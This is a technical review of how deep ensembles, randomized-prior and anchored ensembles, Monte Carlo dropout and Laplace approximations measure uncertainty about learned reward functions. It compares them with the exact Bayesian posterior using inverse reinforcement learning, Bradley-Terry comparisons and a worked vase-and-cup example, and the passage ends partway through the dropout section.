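# Ensembles, dropout and Laplace approximations as measures of uncertainty about a learned reward

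## Learned rewards and what a posterior over them would say

A reward function assigns a number to each situation an artificial agent can reach, and a reinforcement learning algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total. Writing the function by hand is hard. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a robot task as simple as inserting a peg has a non-trivial reward function when the robot works from camera pixels. Engineers therefore often learn the reward from people. They record an expert doing the task, or ask people which of two attempts is better, and fit a neural network, the reward model, to the data. Training produces one reward function, but many others would fit the same data about as well, and some of them would make an agent behave differently.

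Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and Laplace approximations estimate the uncertainty of such a network with little compute. Each produces a collection or distribution of rewards, and its spread (the standard deviation or variance) is the measure of uncertainty. These methods are used in place of the reward posterior, which is the probability distribution over reward functions given a prior, a model of how people act or judge, and the data. To judge them, one needs to know what the posterior would contain.

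### One behaviour, several rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, the recorded behaviour of an expert. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The usual setting for inverse reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

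Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a person who shows a robot once how to place a vase in the centre of a table. The person may want the vase in the centre, above a cup that happens to stand just below the centre, or anywhere on the table. A reward for the centre and a reward for being above the cup lead to the same placement unless the cup moves. If somebody moves the cup to a corner, a robot that has learned the wrong one of these two rewards will put the vase in the wrong place.

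As in the vase example, several rewards can explain the same behaviour in other problems. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a four-state problem. The expert keeps trying to reach one state, and from there chance either returns it to that state or moves it to one of two others. A high reward at any of those three states explains the policy. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mentions the degenerate solution of a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the more general point that infinitely many reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour.

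### The likelihood of a demonstration

Ramachandran and Amir's answer was to keep all the candidates and weight them. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R),$$

where $R$ is a candidate reward function, $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $P(R)$ is the prior, the probability of $R$ before anyone sees the data. The likelihood $P(D \mid R)$ is the probability that an expert who cared about $R$ would have acted as the recordings show. In the form that Brown and Niekum use, it is

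$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{e^{\,c\,Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\,c\,Q^*_R(s,b)}}.$$

The product runs over every recorded pair of a state $s$ and the action $a$ the expert took there. $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the expected total discounted reward under $R$ for taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The sum in the denominator runs over all actions $b$ available in $s$, so the probabilities add up to one. The constant $c$ is our confidence in the expert. The expert picks actions at random when $c = 0$ and almost always picks the best one when $c$ is large.

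Suppose the only free spots for the vase are the centre and the edge, a right placement is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and $c = 5$. Placing the vase ends the task, so $Q^*$ is the immediate reward. Under either the centre reward or the cup reward, the person chooses the centre with probability $e^5/(e^5+1)$, about 0.993. Under the indifferent reward, which gives 1 for either spot, the probability is 0.5. If all three rewards start out equally probable, one demonstration of the person choosing the centre makes the centre reward about twice as probable as the indifferent one, and ten make it more than 900 times as probable. The centre and cup rewards remain equally probable after any number of these demonstrations.

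### Why this likelihood is expensive

The term $Q^*_R$ is slow to compute. The posterior generally has no formula, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo. They start from some reward, propose a small change, and accept or reject it based on the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old one. Each proposal is a new reward function, so the sampler must solve a new planning problem before it can compute the likelihood. To save time, their sampler keeps the last optimal policy and, whenever the new reward makes it suboptimal, updates it with a few steps of policy iteration, a standard planning method. This works when the states fit into a table, as in their random test problems, which had between 10 and 1,000 states.

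A reward network that reads images has no such table. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) notes that reinforcement learning on complex visual control tasks can take several hours or even days for one reward. At one hour each, 100,000 sampled rewards would take more than eleven years. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning had so far worked only in relatively simple environments, such as small discrete decision processes.

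### The likelihood of a comparison

Comparisons avoid the planning problem. Brown, Coleman and colleagues show pairs of trajectories, that is, recorded sequences of states, with a label that says which one is better. They then use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(\mathcal{P} \mid R_\theta) = \prod_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}} \sigma\big(\beta\,[R_\theta(\tau_j) - R_\theta(\tau_i)]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

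Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of labelled pairs, and in each pair the labeller preferred trajectory $\tau_j$ to trajectory $\tau_i$. $R_\theta$ is the reward network with weights $\theta$, and $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the sum of its outputs over the states of $\tau$. The constant $\beta$ plays the same role for the labeller as $c$ does for the expert. The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns the scaled reward difference into a probability, which is one half when the rewards are equal and close to one when $\tau_j$ has a much higher reward. A computer can evaluate the formula by adding up network outputs, because the formula doesn't refer to optimal behaviour.

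With this likelihood, Brown, Coleman and colleagues drew 100,000 posterior samples for Atari games in five minutes on a personal laptop. The sampling was also fast partly because they first trained the network, then froze everything except its last layer and sampled only that layer's weights. The samples therefore cover different weightings of one fixed set of features, and a reward that depends on a feature the network never learned gets zero probability.

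Reward models for language use the same likelihood, but compare two responses to one prompt instead of two trajectories. Most measurements of ensembles, dropout and Laplace approximations on rewards come from these models, and applying the results to demonstrations requires care. A labeller in a comparison study can also answer questions that no demonstration raises, such as which table looks better with the cup in the corner. Gleave and Toyer make this point in favour of actively chosen comparisons, and add that these comparisons demand more mental effort from the user.

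### How one network learns from demonstrations

Most work on demonstrations with neural rewards looks for one good reward instead of the full posterior. The common recipe goes back to *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). In its simplest form, which suits environments without randomness, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. As *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) describes the causal version, many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so the method breaks the tie by choosing, among all policies that match the expert's long-run statistics, the one with the most random choice of actions. The result is a single reward, with no record of the others that are still compatible with the demonstrations.

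Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the training gradient for a neural network:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_D}{\partial \theta} = \left(\mu_D - \mathbb{E}[\mu]\right)\cdot\frac{\partial r_\theta}{\partial \theta}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, $r_\theta$ is the network's reward for each state, $\mu_D$ is the number of times the expert visited each state, and $\mathbb{E}[\mu]$ is the expected number of visits by a learner acting on the current reward. In each training step, the network computes a reward for every state, and a planning routine turns those rewards into a policy. The algorithm uses that policy and the transition probabilities to compute the learner's expected visits, subtracts them from the expert's, and backpropagates the difference through the network. This raises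 the reward where the expert goes more often than the learner and lowers it where the learner goes more often. *Watch This* (2016) used this gradient to learn costs for path planning in urban environments.

On the vase table, a network that starts with equal rewards for centre and edge produces a learner that visits each half the time, while the expert visits only the centre. The expert's visit frequency minus the learner's is +0.5 at the centre and −0.5 at the edge, so the update moves the two rewards apart. If no training problem contains the table with the cup in the corner, the expert and learner both have zero visits to its states, and the gradient for those states is zero. The network still assigns them rewards, which depend on its starting weights and on how it generalizes from the tables it trained on.

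Each of these training steps requires solving a planning problem, as does each proposal of the Bayesian sampler. Training takes less computation because a gradient gives the direction in which to change every weight at once, while Brown, Coleman and colleagues say that Markov chain Monte Carlo is often hard to scale to deep networks. Roy describes later algorithms that also reduce the computation spent on planning by only partly updating the policy between reward updates.

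Wulfmeier and colleagues train a single network with a penalty on large weights, and describe this as a search for the most probable weights, with the penalty acting as the prior. This finds a peak of the posterior but doesn't measure its width. The posterior also differs slightly from Ramachandran and Amir's, because the maximum-entropy expert keeps randomizing at every later step, whereas $Q^*_R$ assumes optimal behaviour after the current action.

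### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the labels or the behaviour itself, which more data would not reduce. Suppose labellers split 60 to 40 between two responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$, that split corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. Epistemic uncertainty about this difference is much smaller after ten thousand labels than after ten, but the next labeller still has a 40% chance of choosing the less popular response.

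A reward posterior describes epistemic uncertainty, while the likelihood represents aleatoric uncertainty through $c$ or $\beta$. A single predicted probability doesn't separate the two. An average preference probability of 0.5 can mean that every plausible reward gives 0.5, so the options are about equally good. It can also mean that half of the plausible rewards give 0.99 and half give 0.01, in which case one option may be much worse than the other and we don't know which. Only the disagreement between the rewards distinguishes these cases. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, but its aleatoric part is the risk from random transitions in the environment.

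### Three sources of spread

When two networks trained on the same data return different rewards, the difference can have three sources.

Reward ambiguity is the kind of ambiguity that matters for safety, because the data don't determine which reward is correct and the candidates would lead to different behaviour, as with the centre reward and the cup reward. Gleave and Toyer warn that such differences may affect the best policy only in states that the expert's demonstrations never included.

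Two rewards with different values are equivalent if they lead an agent to behave the same way. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy, and neither do some other transformations. This was a problem for Brown and Niekum when they tried to bound how much reward a learned policy loses. Multiplying the reward by a positive number could make the loss any size, so they fixed the scale by making the absolute values of the reward's feature weights sum to one. If the members of an ensemble differ only in scale, their raw spread can be large even though they all imply the same behavior.

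Optimization noise comes from the random seed, the order of the data or when training stopped. It overlaps with ambiguity, because two seeds may well land on the centre reward and the cup reward, and their spread then reveals a real ambiguity. But how often the seeds land on each reward depends on the network and the optimizer rather than on a prior that anyone chose. If nine seeds in ten give the centre reward, that isn't evidence that the centre reward is nine times as probable as the cup reward.

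### Three tests for a substitute

Some properties of an exact posterior can be checked without computing it. The most familiar is that it narrows as data accumulate, at least on questions that the data bear on. For example, ten demonstrations nearly eliminated the reward that is indifferent to the vase. Because different rewards can be equivalent, narrowing should be measured on a quantity that equivalent rewards share, such as which action is best, or a reward difference after fixing the scale.

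The posterior should also stay wide where the data give no information. Even many demonstrations with the cup below the centre may not reduce the uncertainty about the table with the cup in the corner. Brown, Cui and Niekum saw something similar in a driving simulator, where they sampled rewards from a posterior and looked for the states where the learned policy might lose most. As they supplied more initial demonstrations, those states shifted to rarer situations and corner cases that the demonstrations had not covered. They used a high quantile of the policy's possible loss as their measure because it captures ambiguity that matters for choosing actions, which the variance of the reward may not.

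The last test concerns what the width depends on. A posterior depends on the stated prior, but not on a learning rate, seed or number of epochs. Changing $c$ or $\beta$ may also change the posterior, since these are part of the stated model of the person. Ramachandran and Amir discuss several priors: a uniform prior for complete ignorance, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior where most states should have negligible rewards, and a Beta distribution where a few goal states should stand out. On the vase table, the centre reward and the cup reward explain the demonstrations equally well, so a prior that favours the centre reward by nine to one gives a posterior of nine to one, however many demonstrations there are. The last two tests are therefore hard to separate, because the posterior equals the prior where the data are uninformative, and a method without a stated prior has no definite correct answer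 there.

### The methods and their costs

A deep ensemble trains several networks on the same task from different random seeds and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. In the bootstrap variant, each network also gets its own resampling of the data. A randomized-prior ensemble ties each network to its own random function or random starting weights, which serve as a sample from a prior. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network and repeats each prediction with random units switched off. A last-layer Laplace approximation trains one network and puts a Gaussian around the weights of its final layer, which is wider in directions where the loss is flatter.

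| Method | Training runs | Forward passes per scored input |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of *k* networks | *k* | *k* |
| Randomized-prior ensemble of *k* networks | *k* | *k*, or 2*k* if each member adds a separate fixed random network |
| Monte Carlo dropout with *T* masks | 1 | *T* |
| Last-layer Laplace approximation | 1, plus a pass over the training data to measure curvature | 1, plus a small matrix calculation |

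These counts assume complete, separate networks. Large language reward models have a large pretrained backbone that computes features and a small head that turns them into a reward. Ensemble members can share a frozen backbone, which runs only once, and each have their own head. This takes far less compute but also greatly limits how much the members can differ.

Training a reward model on comparisons is ordinary supervised learning, but training one on demonstrations requires planning or reinforcement learning within every run, and an ensemble of five repeats that work five times. Dropout and the Laplace approximation avoid the repetition. The Laplace approximation still requires some planning, because under the maximum-entropy likelihood the curvature depends on how the states the learner visits change with the reward's weights.

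## Theory: what the spread of an ensemble measures

The members of an ensemble differ because something random differed in their training: the starting weights, the order of the data, the data themselves, or a random function that the designer added. Training removes some of these differences and leaves others. Whether the remaining spread resembles a reward posterior depends on seemingly minor training details, such as whether a penalty pulls the weights toward zero or toward their starting values.

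### Deep ensembles and bootstrap ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the standard recipe. Choose a loss that is lowest on average when the network predicts the true probabilities, such as the negative log-likelihood. Give $M$ networks different random starting weights, train each one separately on the whole data set in its own random order, and average their predictions. Five networks is the recommended default. An optional step also trains on slightly altered inputs to smooth the predictions. For a reward model trained on comparisons, the loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry likelihood, and the spread at an input $x$ is

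$$u(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(R_{\theta_m}(x)-\bar R(x)\big)^2},$$

where $R_{\theta_m}$ is the reward from member $m$ and $\bar R$ is the average over members.

The recipe has no stated prior, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented it as a non-Bayesian alternative. For regression, they also trained each network to predict the variance of the label noise, and added this to the variance between networks. On a toy problem with 20 noisy points, the variance between networks alone was a worse measure of uncertainty than the full method. But their goal was to predict new noisy labels, whereas $u(x)$ should leave label noise out.

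A bootstrap ensemble also varies the data. For each network, the ordinary version draws $N$ items with replacement from a data set of $N$ items. The chance that an item appears at least once is $1-(1-1/N)^N$, about 63% for large $N$, so each network misses more than a third of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues got worse results with bootstrapping than with training every network on the full data set.

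A simpler version flips a fair coin for each data point and each network. Depending on the result, the point gets weight 2 or 0 in that network's loss, so its average weight is 1, and the weights stay fixed throughout training. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, call this the double-or-nothing bootstrap and store the coin flips with each data point as it arrives. Their agent for Atari games used a shared network with ten output heads. Its performance hardly depended on how much data the heads shared, so the researchers trained every head on all the data and relied on random initial parameters to make the heads differ.

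They described the random starting weights as a kind of prior, but warned that this would not always work. One reason they gave for its success was that each head in their agent learns from its own moving targets, so small initial differences can grow. This explanation doesn't apply to reward models trained on comparisons, because they all fit the same fixed labels.

### Adding a prior on purpose

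Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build each member of a randomized-prior ensemble as follows:

1. Draw random starting weights for a trainable network.
2. Perturb the data, either by adding noise to the labels or by resampling.
3. Draw a second random network, the prior function, and freeze it.
4. Train the first network so that the sum of the two networks fits the perturbed data.
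5. Use the sum as the member's prediction.

Where there are data, each member's trainable network learns to cancel what its prior function adds, so the members' predictions converge. Far from the data, training doesn't force this cancellation, so the predictions can stay different.

A related method replaces the second network with a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta_m-\theta_m^{0}\rVert^2$ added to the loss of member $m$, where $\theta_m^{0}$ denotes that member's random starting weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, call this anchored ensembling, although they got better results when they drew the anchor point separately from the starting weights. Ordinary weight decay is the same penalty with zero in place of $\theta_m^{0}$.

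Researchers also train language reward models this way. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) penalizes the distance from the starting weights and interprets the reward function at those weights as a sample from a prior. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, applies a similar penalty to each of several small reward heads. It also penalizes the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so without this term the comparisons would not determine that constant. Neither paper's loss adds noise to the labels.

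### Why this can give an exact posterior

For linear models with Gaussian noise, label noise and a random anchor together produce exact posterior samples. Suppose the reward is $R(x)=\theta^\top x$, where $x$ is a list of features, and people give numerical ratings $y_i=\theta^\top x_i+\text{noise}$ with noise variance $s^2$. Let the prior on $\theta$ be Gaussian with mean $\bar\theta$ and variance $v$ in every direction. With the features of all rated outcomes as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the ratings in a vector $y$, the posterior is Gaussian with

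$$\text{mean } A^{-1}\!\left(\frac{X^\top y}{s^2}+\frac{\bar\theta}{v}\right),\qquad \text{covariance } A^{-1},\qquad A=\frac{X^\top X}{s^2}+\frac{I}{v}.$$

To make one ensemble member, add fresh noise of variance $s^2$ to every rating, which gives $\tilde y$, and draw an anchor $\tilde\theta$ from the prior. Then minimize

$$\frac{1}{s^2}\lVert\tilde y-X\theta\rVert^2+\frac{1}{v}\lVert\theta-\tilde\theta\rVert^2 .$$

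Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\hat\theta=A^{-1}\!\left(\frac{X^\top\tilde y}{s^2}+\frac{\tilde\theta}{v}\right).$$

This is a linear function of Gaussian variables, so $\hat\theta$ is Gaussian as well. Since $\tilde y$ averages to $y$ and $\tilde\theta$ averages to $\bar\theta$, the mean of $\hat\theta$ is the posterior mean. Its covariance is

$$A^{-1}\!\left(\frac{X^\top (s^2 I)X}{s^4}+\frac{vI}{v^2}\right)\!A^{-1}=A^{-1}\!\left(\frac{X^\top X}{s^2}+\frac{I}{v}\right)\!A^{-1}=A^{-1}.$$

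Each member is therefore an independent draw from the exact posterior. The label noise supplies the first term in the brackets and the random anchor the second, so leaving out either one makes the covariance too small. Osband and colleagues (2018) prove this for both the anchor and the frozen prior function, which are equivalent in a linear model.

### An example with two weights

Let $x_1$ be 1 if a vase stands in the centre of a table and $x_2$ be 1 if it stands above a cup, and let each be 0 otherwise. The reward is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and each weight has prior $N(0,1)$. A person gives a rating of 1 to a vase in the centre with no cup below it, and the rating noise has variance 1. This rating provides information only about $w_1$. In the formula above, $A$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, so $w_1$ has posterior mean 0.5 and variance 0.5, while $w_2$ keeps its prior mean of 0 and variance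 of 1.

Suppose we now train large ensembles on this one rating. With ordinary weight decay, each member minimizes $(1-w_1)^2+w_1^2+w_2^2$. Every seed ends at the only minimum, $w_1=0.5$, $w_2=0$, so both variances are zero.

Without a penalty, gradient descent moves $w_1$ to 1 in every member. The loss doesn't depend on $w_2$, so $w_2$ stays at its random starting value. If the starting values are drawn from $N(0,1)$, the variance across members is 0 for $w_1$ and 1 for $w_2$.

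Suppose instead that each member is penalized for moving away from its own random start $(a_1,a_2)$. The minimum is then at $w_1=(1+a_1)/2$ and $w_2=a_2$, so the weights have variances $1/4$ and 1 across members. If each member also gets its own label noise $\varepsilon$ of variance 1, the first weight becomes $(1+\varepsilon+a_1)/2$. Its variance is $(1+1)/4=0.5$, which matches the posterior.

In the 0-or-2 bootstrap with weight decay, the rating has weight $W$ and each member's first weight ends at $W/(W+1)$, which is 0 for half of the members and 2/3 for the other half. Across members, the first weight has mean 1/3 and variance $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac49-\tfrac19=\tfrac19$. The second weight is always zero.

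| Ensemble | Variance of $w_1$ | Variance of $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.5 | 1 |
| Different seeds, penalty toward zero | 0 | 0 |
| No penalty, starts drawn from $N(0,1)$ | 0 | 1 |
| No penalty, one start shared by all members | 0 | 0 |
| 0-or-2 bootstrap, penalty toward zero | 1/9 | 0 |
| Penalty toward each member's random start | 0.25 | 1 |
| Same, with noise added to the label | 0.5 | 1 |

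A Laplace approximation would also give 0.5 and 1, because this posterior is itself Gaussian.

### Random starting weights as a prior

If we accept the distribution of starting weights as the prior, the distribution of $w_2$ across seeds matches the posterior exactly, so the differences between seeds are more than optimization noise. The data have no effect on this weight, so each member keeps its prior sample. Pearce and colleagues prove more generally that, under Gaussian assumptions, the spread of an anchored ensemble is correct for weights that don't affect the likelihood of the data and usually too small for the others.

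Weight decay or a shared starting point removes this spread. Resampling can't restore it, because no reweighting of the ratings contains information about the cup. Osband and colleagues describe the same problem in reinforcement learning in the 2018 paper. If an agent has seen only zero rewards, every resampling of its data also contains only zeros, so all members of a bootstrap ensemble may predict zero everywhere.

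Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, prove that an ensemble whose members differ only in their seeds has no spread in linear regression with a strictly convex loss. The argument extends to language reward models that are linear heads on one frozen backbone, because the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the head's weights and weight decay makes the minimum unique. If training converges, different seeds give identical rewards, so any spread comes from stopping early.

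The vase demonstrations from the previous section fit the same pattern. When the cup is directly below the centre, both features are 1, so a rating depends only on the sum $w_1+w_2$. If somebody moves the cup to a corner, the choice between the centre and the cup depends on the difference $w_1-w_2$, which the rating doesn't constrain. The posterior variance of this difference is 2, the same as under the prior. An ensemble whose members start from random weights preserves this variance, whether or not they are penalized for moving away from those weights. Weight decay instead gives $w_1=w_2=1/3$ in every member, so all members rate the two places as equally good, and a user could mistake this agreement for confidence.

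The preserved spread depends on the scale of the random starting weights. The defaults in machine-learning libraries are meant to keep training stable and don't express anyone's beliefs about rewards. Doubling the standard deviation of the starting weights would double the spread of $w_2$, even if the data stayed the same.

### Directions that the data do touch

Random starts are less reliable for $w_1$. Suppose the same person gives $n$ ratings of vases in the centre, each with noise variance 1. The posterior variance of $w_1$ is $1/(n+1)$. If each ensemble member is penalised for moving away from its random start, but no noise is added to the labels, the ensemble's variance is $1/(n+1)^2$, which shrinks much too fast. After ten ratings the two variances are about 0.091 and 0.008, so the ensemble's standard deviation is less than a third of the correct one. Without a penalty, the spread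 is zero from the first rating on, even though that rating was noisy.

Larger random starts don't solve the problem. In the one-rating example, raising the variance of $w_1$ from 0.25 to 0.5 requires drawing the starts with variance 2, which also raises the variance of $w_2$ from 1 to 2. Dwaracherla and colleagues (2022) prove that this trade-off is general. When the data are much more informative in some directions than in others, an ensemble with random priors, unperturbed data and a correct mean must differ from the posterior, however one tunes it. By their measure of distance between distributions, the best starting variance in the example is 1.5, which gives variances of 0.375 for $w_1$ and 1.5 for $w_2$.

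Pearce and colleagues derive a different correction that needs no label noise. They draw the anchor with a larger variance only in the directions that the data inform, so in this example the variance is 2 for $w_1$ and 1 for $w_2$. This recovers the posterior but requires knowing beforehand how much the data inform each weight. That is impractical for a neural network, so they instead draw the anchor from the prior and accept some underestimation.

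### What carries over to deep networks

The loss of a deep network has many minima, so training runs with different seeds can end in different places, even with weight decay. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared the predictions of trained networks. Networks with different random starts computed clearly different functions, but networks sampled along a single training run made similar predictions, even though their weights were often far apart. Comparing predictions is the right test because two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function, for example when they have the same hidden units in a different order.

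*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) likewise describes separately trained networks as reliably reaching different basins, or low-loss regions of weight space. It also recounts an earlier finding by Frankle and colleagues that if copies of one network train together briefly and then continue with different data orders, they can end up with weights connected by a straight line along which the loss does not rise much. Data order alone may therefore produce much less variety than separate starts. This matters for ensembles of language reward models, whose members often start from the same pretrained weights.

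Very wide networks allow an exact calculation. As a network's layers grow wider, under a suitable scaling, its behaviour during training approaches that of a linear model with fixed features. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, start from a known formula for such a network after training on squared error:

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(y-f_0(X)\big).$$

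Here $f_0$ is the random function that the network computes before training, and $f_0(X)$ contains its outputs on the training inputs. The kernel $\Theta$ measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. At each training input, the correction makes every network's output equal the label, so the ensemble has no spread there. At an input where $\Theta(x,X)$ is close to zero, the correction is also close to zero and each network stays near its random initial output, much as $w_2$ kept its initial value in the example.

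In between, the ensemble's spread does not match a posterior's. The random function $f_0$ has covariance $K$, which is the final layer's contribution to $\Theta$, while the correction uses all of $\Theta$, including the earlier layers' contributions. A posterior would need the same kernel in both parts, up to a constant factor. He and colleagues therefore add a frozen random function with covariance $\Theta-K$ to each network. In the wide limit, each trained network is then an exact posterior sample for noise-free labels, and they prove that these ensembles make more conservative predictions than standard ones. Noisy labels again require noise on the training targets and a penalty toward a random draw.

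Real networks have finite width, and their features change during training. Pearce and colleagues compared anchored ensembles with an exact Gaussian process, the wide-network limit of a Bayesian neural network, on Boston house-price data. The two sets of predictions moved closer as the networks grew wider and the ensemble larger, but a small gap remained with 40 networks of 1,024 units each.

They also trained ensembles of five networks on pictures of clothing. On unrelated photographs, 30% of the predictions were highly confident with no penalty, 11.5% with a penalty toward zero (weight decay) and 6.5% with a penalty toward random anchors. On images of random noise, the shares were 4.5%, 14.3% and 0.6%. Anchoring gave the fewest overconfident predictions in both tests, but the order of the other two changed. In a deep network, an ensemble without a penalty is therefore not always better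 than one with weight decay, although the linear example might suggest that it is.

Where the prior enters can also matter. In a 2018 paper, Osband and colleagues compared frozen prior networks with a penalty toward the starting weights, on tasks where an agent must find a single distant reward. Only the ensemble with frozen prior networks solved the large versions, and the penalty gave little or no benefit. Osband and colleagues suggest that a penalty on a huge number of weights does little to control the function the network computes, and that the starting weights must serve as both a prior and a good place to begin training. These experiments concern exploration with a given reward, so they don't show which method is better for a learned one, but they are a reason for caution about language reward models that rely on the penalty.

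### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

According to He and colleagues, Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that deep ensembles approximate the posterior predictive distribution, which is the average of the predictions from all possible settings of the network's weights, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. Fort and colleagues' results make this plausible. No method can try every setting of a large network's weights, and five networks from different basins may represent the average better than a thousand samples from a single basin, most of which compute nearly the same function. He and colleagues acknowledge that deep ensembles had done better than existing Bayesian neural networks in tests of uncertainty, but say that ensembles lack a principled Bayesian justification.

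The critics point to cases where the correct answer is known. For very wide networks trained on squared error, He and colleagues show that a standard ensemble isn't a sample from any posterior of this kind. Dwaracherla and colleagues object in the 2022 paper that an ensemble of seeds has no spread in linear regression, and so fails the simplest check. They concede that this case is somewhat contrived, because deep networks don't have convex losses, and they find that using different seeds does help in deep networks to some extent.

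Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already proposed another explanation for why ensembles predict well. A Bayesian average assumes that one of the candidate models is true, and puts more and more weight on the best one as data accumulate. An ensemble combines its models, and the combination can be better than any single member when none of them is true. If this explanation is right, the accuracy of ensembles is weak evidence that their spread is the spread of a posterior.

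Part of the disagreement comes from how people score predictions. As the previous section showed, an average probability of 0.5 can come from members that all give 0.5 or from members split evenly between 0.99 and 0.01. Scoring one comparison at a time can't distinguish these ensembles, but scoring two comparisons jointly can if both depend on the same open question. If every member gives 0.5 for both, the ensemble predicts that the two labels will agree half the time. If half of the members give 0.99 for both and half give 0.01 for both, it predicts agreement with probability $0.99^2+0.01^2$, about 0.98.

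In their 2022 experiments, Dwaracherla and colleagues scored ensembles on single predictions and on several predictions jointly. On synthetic classification problems with 100 input dimensions, no ensemble was distinguishable from a single network on single predictions. On joint predictions, ensembles of networks with different random seeds were somewhat better than a single network, and adding random prior functions improved the results much further. On the image data set CIFAR-10, with 100 networks per ensemble, prior functions again made little difference to single predictions but a large difference to joint predictions.

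This supports the critics on the question that matters for rewards. Wilson and Izmailov's claim is about an average prediction, and a method can get the average right but the variation around it wrong. Recent reward models don't depend on the claim, because the designs in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* and *RewardUQ* build a random starting point into the loss. This gives the spread a clearer interpretation, but in the linear example the same design underestimates the variance of $w_1$ by half.

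### From ratings to comparisons and demonstrations

The exact results assume numerical labels with Gaussian noise. A comparison's label is a choice between two options, so one can't add Gaussian noise to it as one can to a rating. The usual replacement is to resample or reweight the comparisons. Dwaracherla and colleagues (2022) found that this helps most when some inputs have much noisier labels than others, which is likely in preference data, where some pairs are obvious and others divide the labellers. The 0-or-2 weights made predictions worse for ensembles of ten networks on clean CIFAR-10 images. After the experimenters corrupted a quarter of the labels in half of the classes, dropping only 10% or 25% of the data for each network improved joint predictions.

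The theory fits demonstrations less closely, because the likelihood of an action depends on the rewards of everything that could happen afterwards. But the maximum-entropy gradient is still zero for states that neither the expert nor the learner visits, so the rewards of those states stay at their random starting values, like $w_2$, if they share no weights with the rest. In a real network they do share weights, so training on other states changes them too.

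Weight decay, which Wulfmeier and colleagues use, can also remove an ensemble's spread. With a linear reward and an environment without randomness, the maximum-entropy likelihood with this penalty has a single best solution, so ensemble members that differ only in their random seed would all reach the same reward after full training.

Resampling is also crude when there are few demonstrations. With only one, the ordinary bootstrap draws the same demonstration for every member. With five demonstrations and 0-or-2 weights, each member has a 1 in 32 chance of training on no data.

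## Theory: what dropout and the Laplace approximation measure

Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation each need only one trained network. Both have Bayesian derivations, and the vase example from the previous section shows how far each derivation can be trusted.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout was originally a defence against overfitting. At each training step it sets a random selection of the network's units to zero. Engineers normally switch it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on:

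1. Train one network with dropout and weight decay in the usual way.
2. Draw a random mask that silences each unit with the same probability as in training.
3. Compute the reward with that mask in place.
4. Repeat with $T$ fresh masks.
5. Take the mean of the $T$ results as the reward and their variance as the uncertainty.

Their formula for the variance of a prediction also adds the variance of the label noise, which should be left out when measuring uncertainty about the learned reward, just as it should be left out of an ensemble's spread.

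Each dropout mask turns the network into one complete reward function, so the same mask should apply to everything being compared. Suppose a trajectory passes through 100 similar states. If one mask covers the whole trajectory, the standard deviation of the total reward is 100 times that of a single state's reward. With a fresh mask for every state, the errors partly cancel and the factor is only 10.

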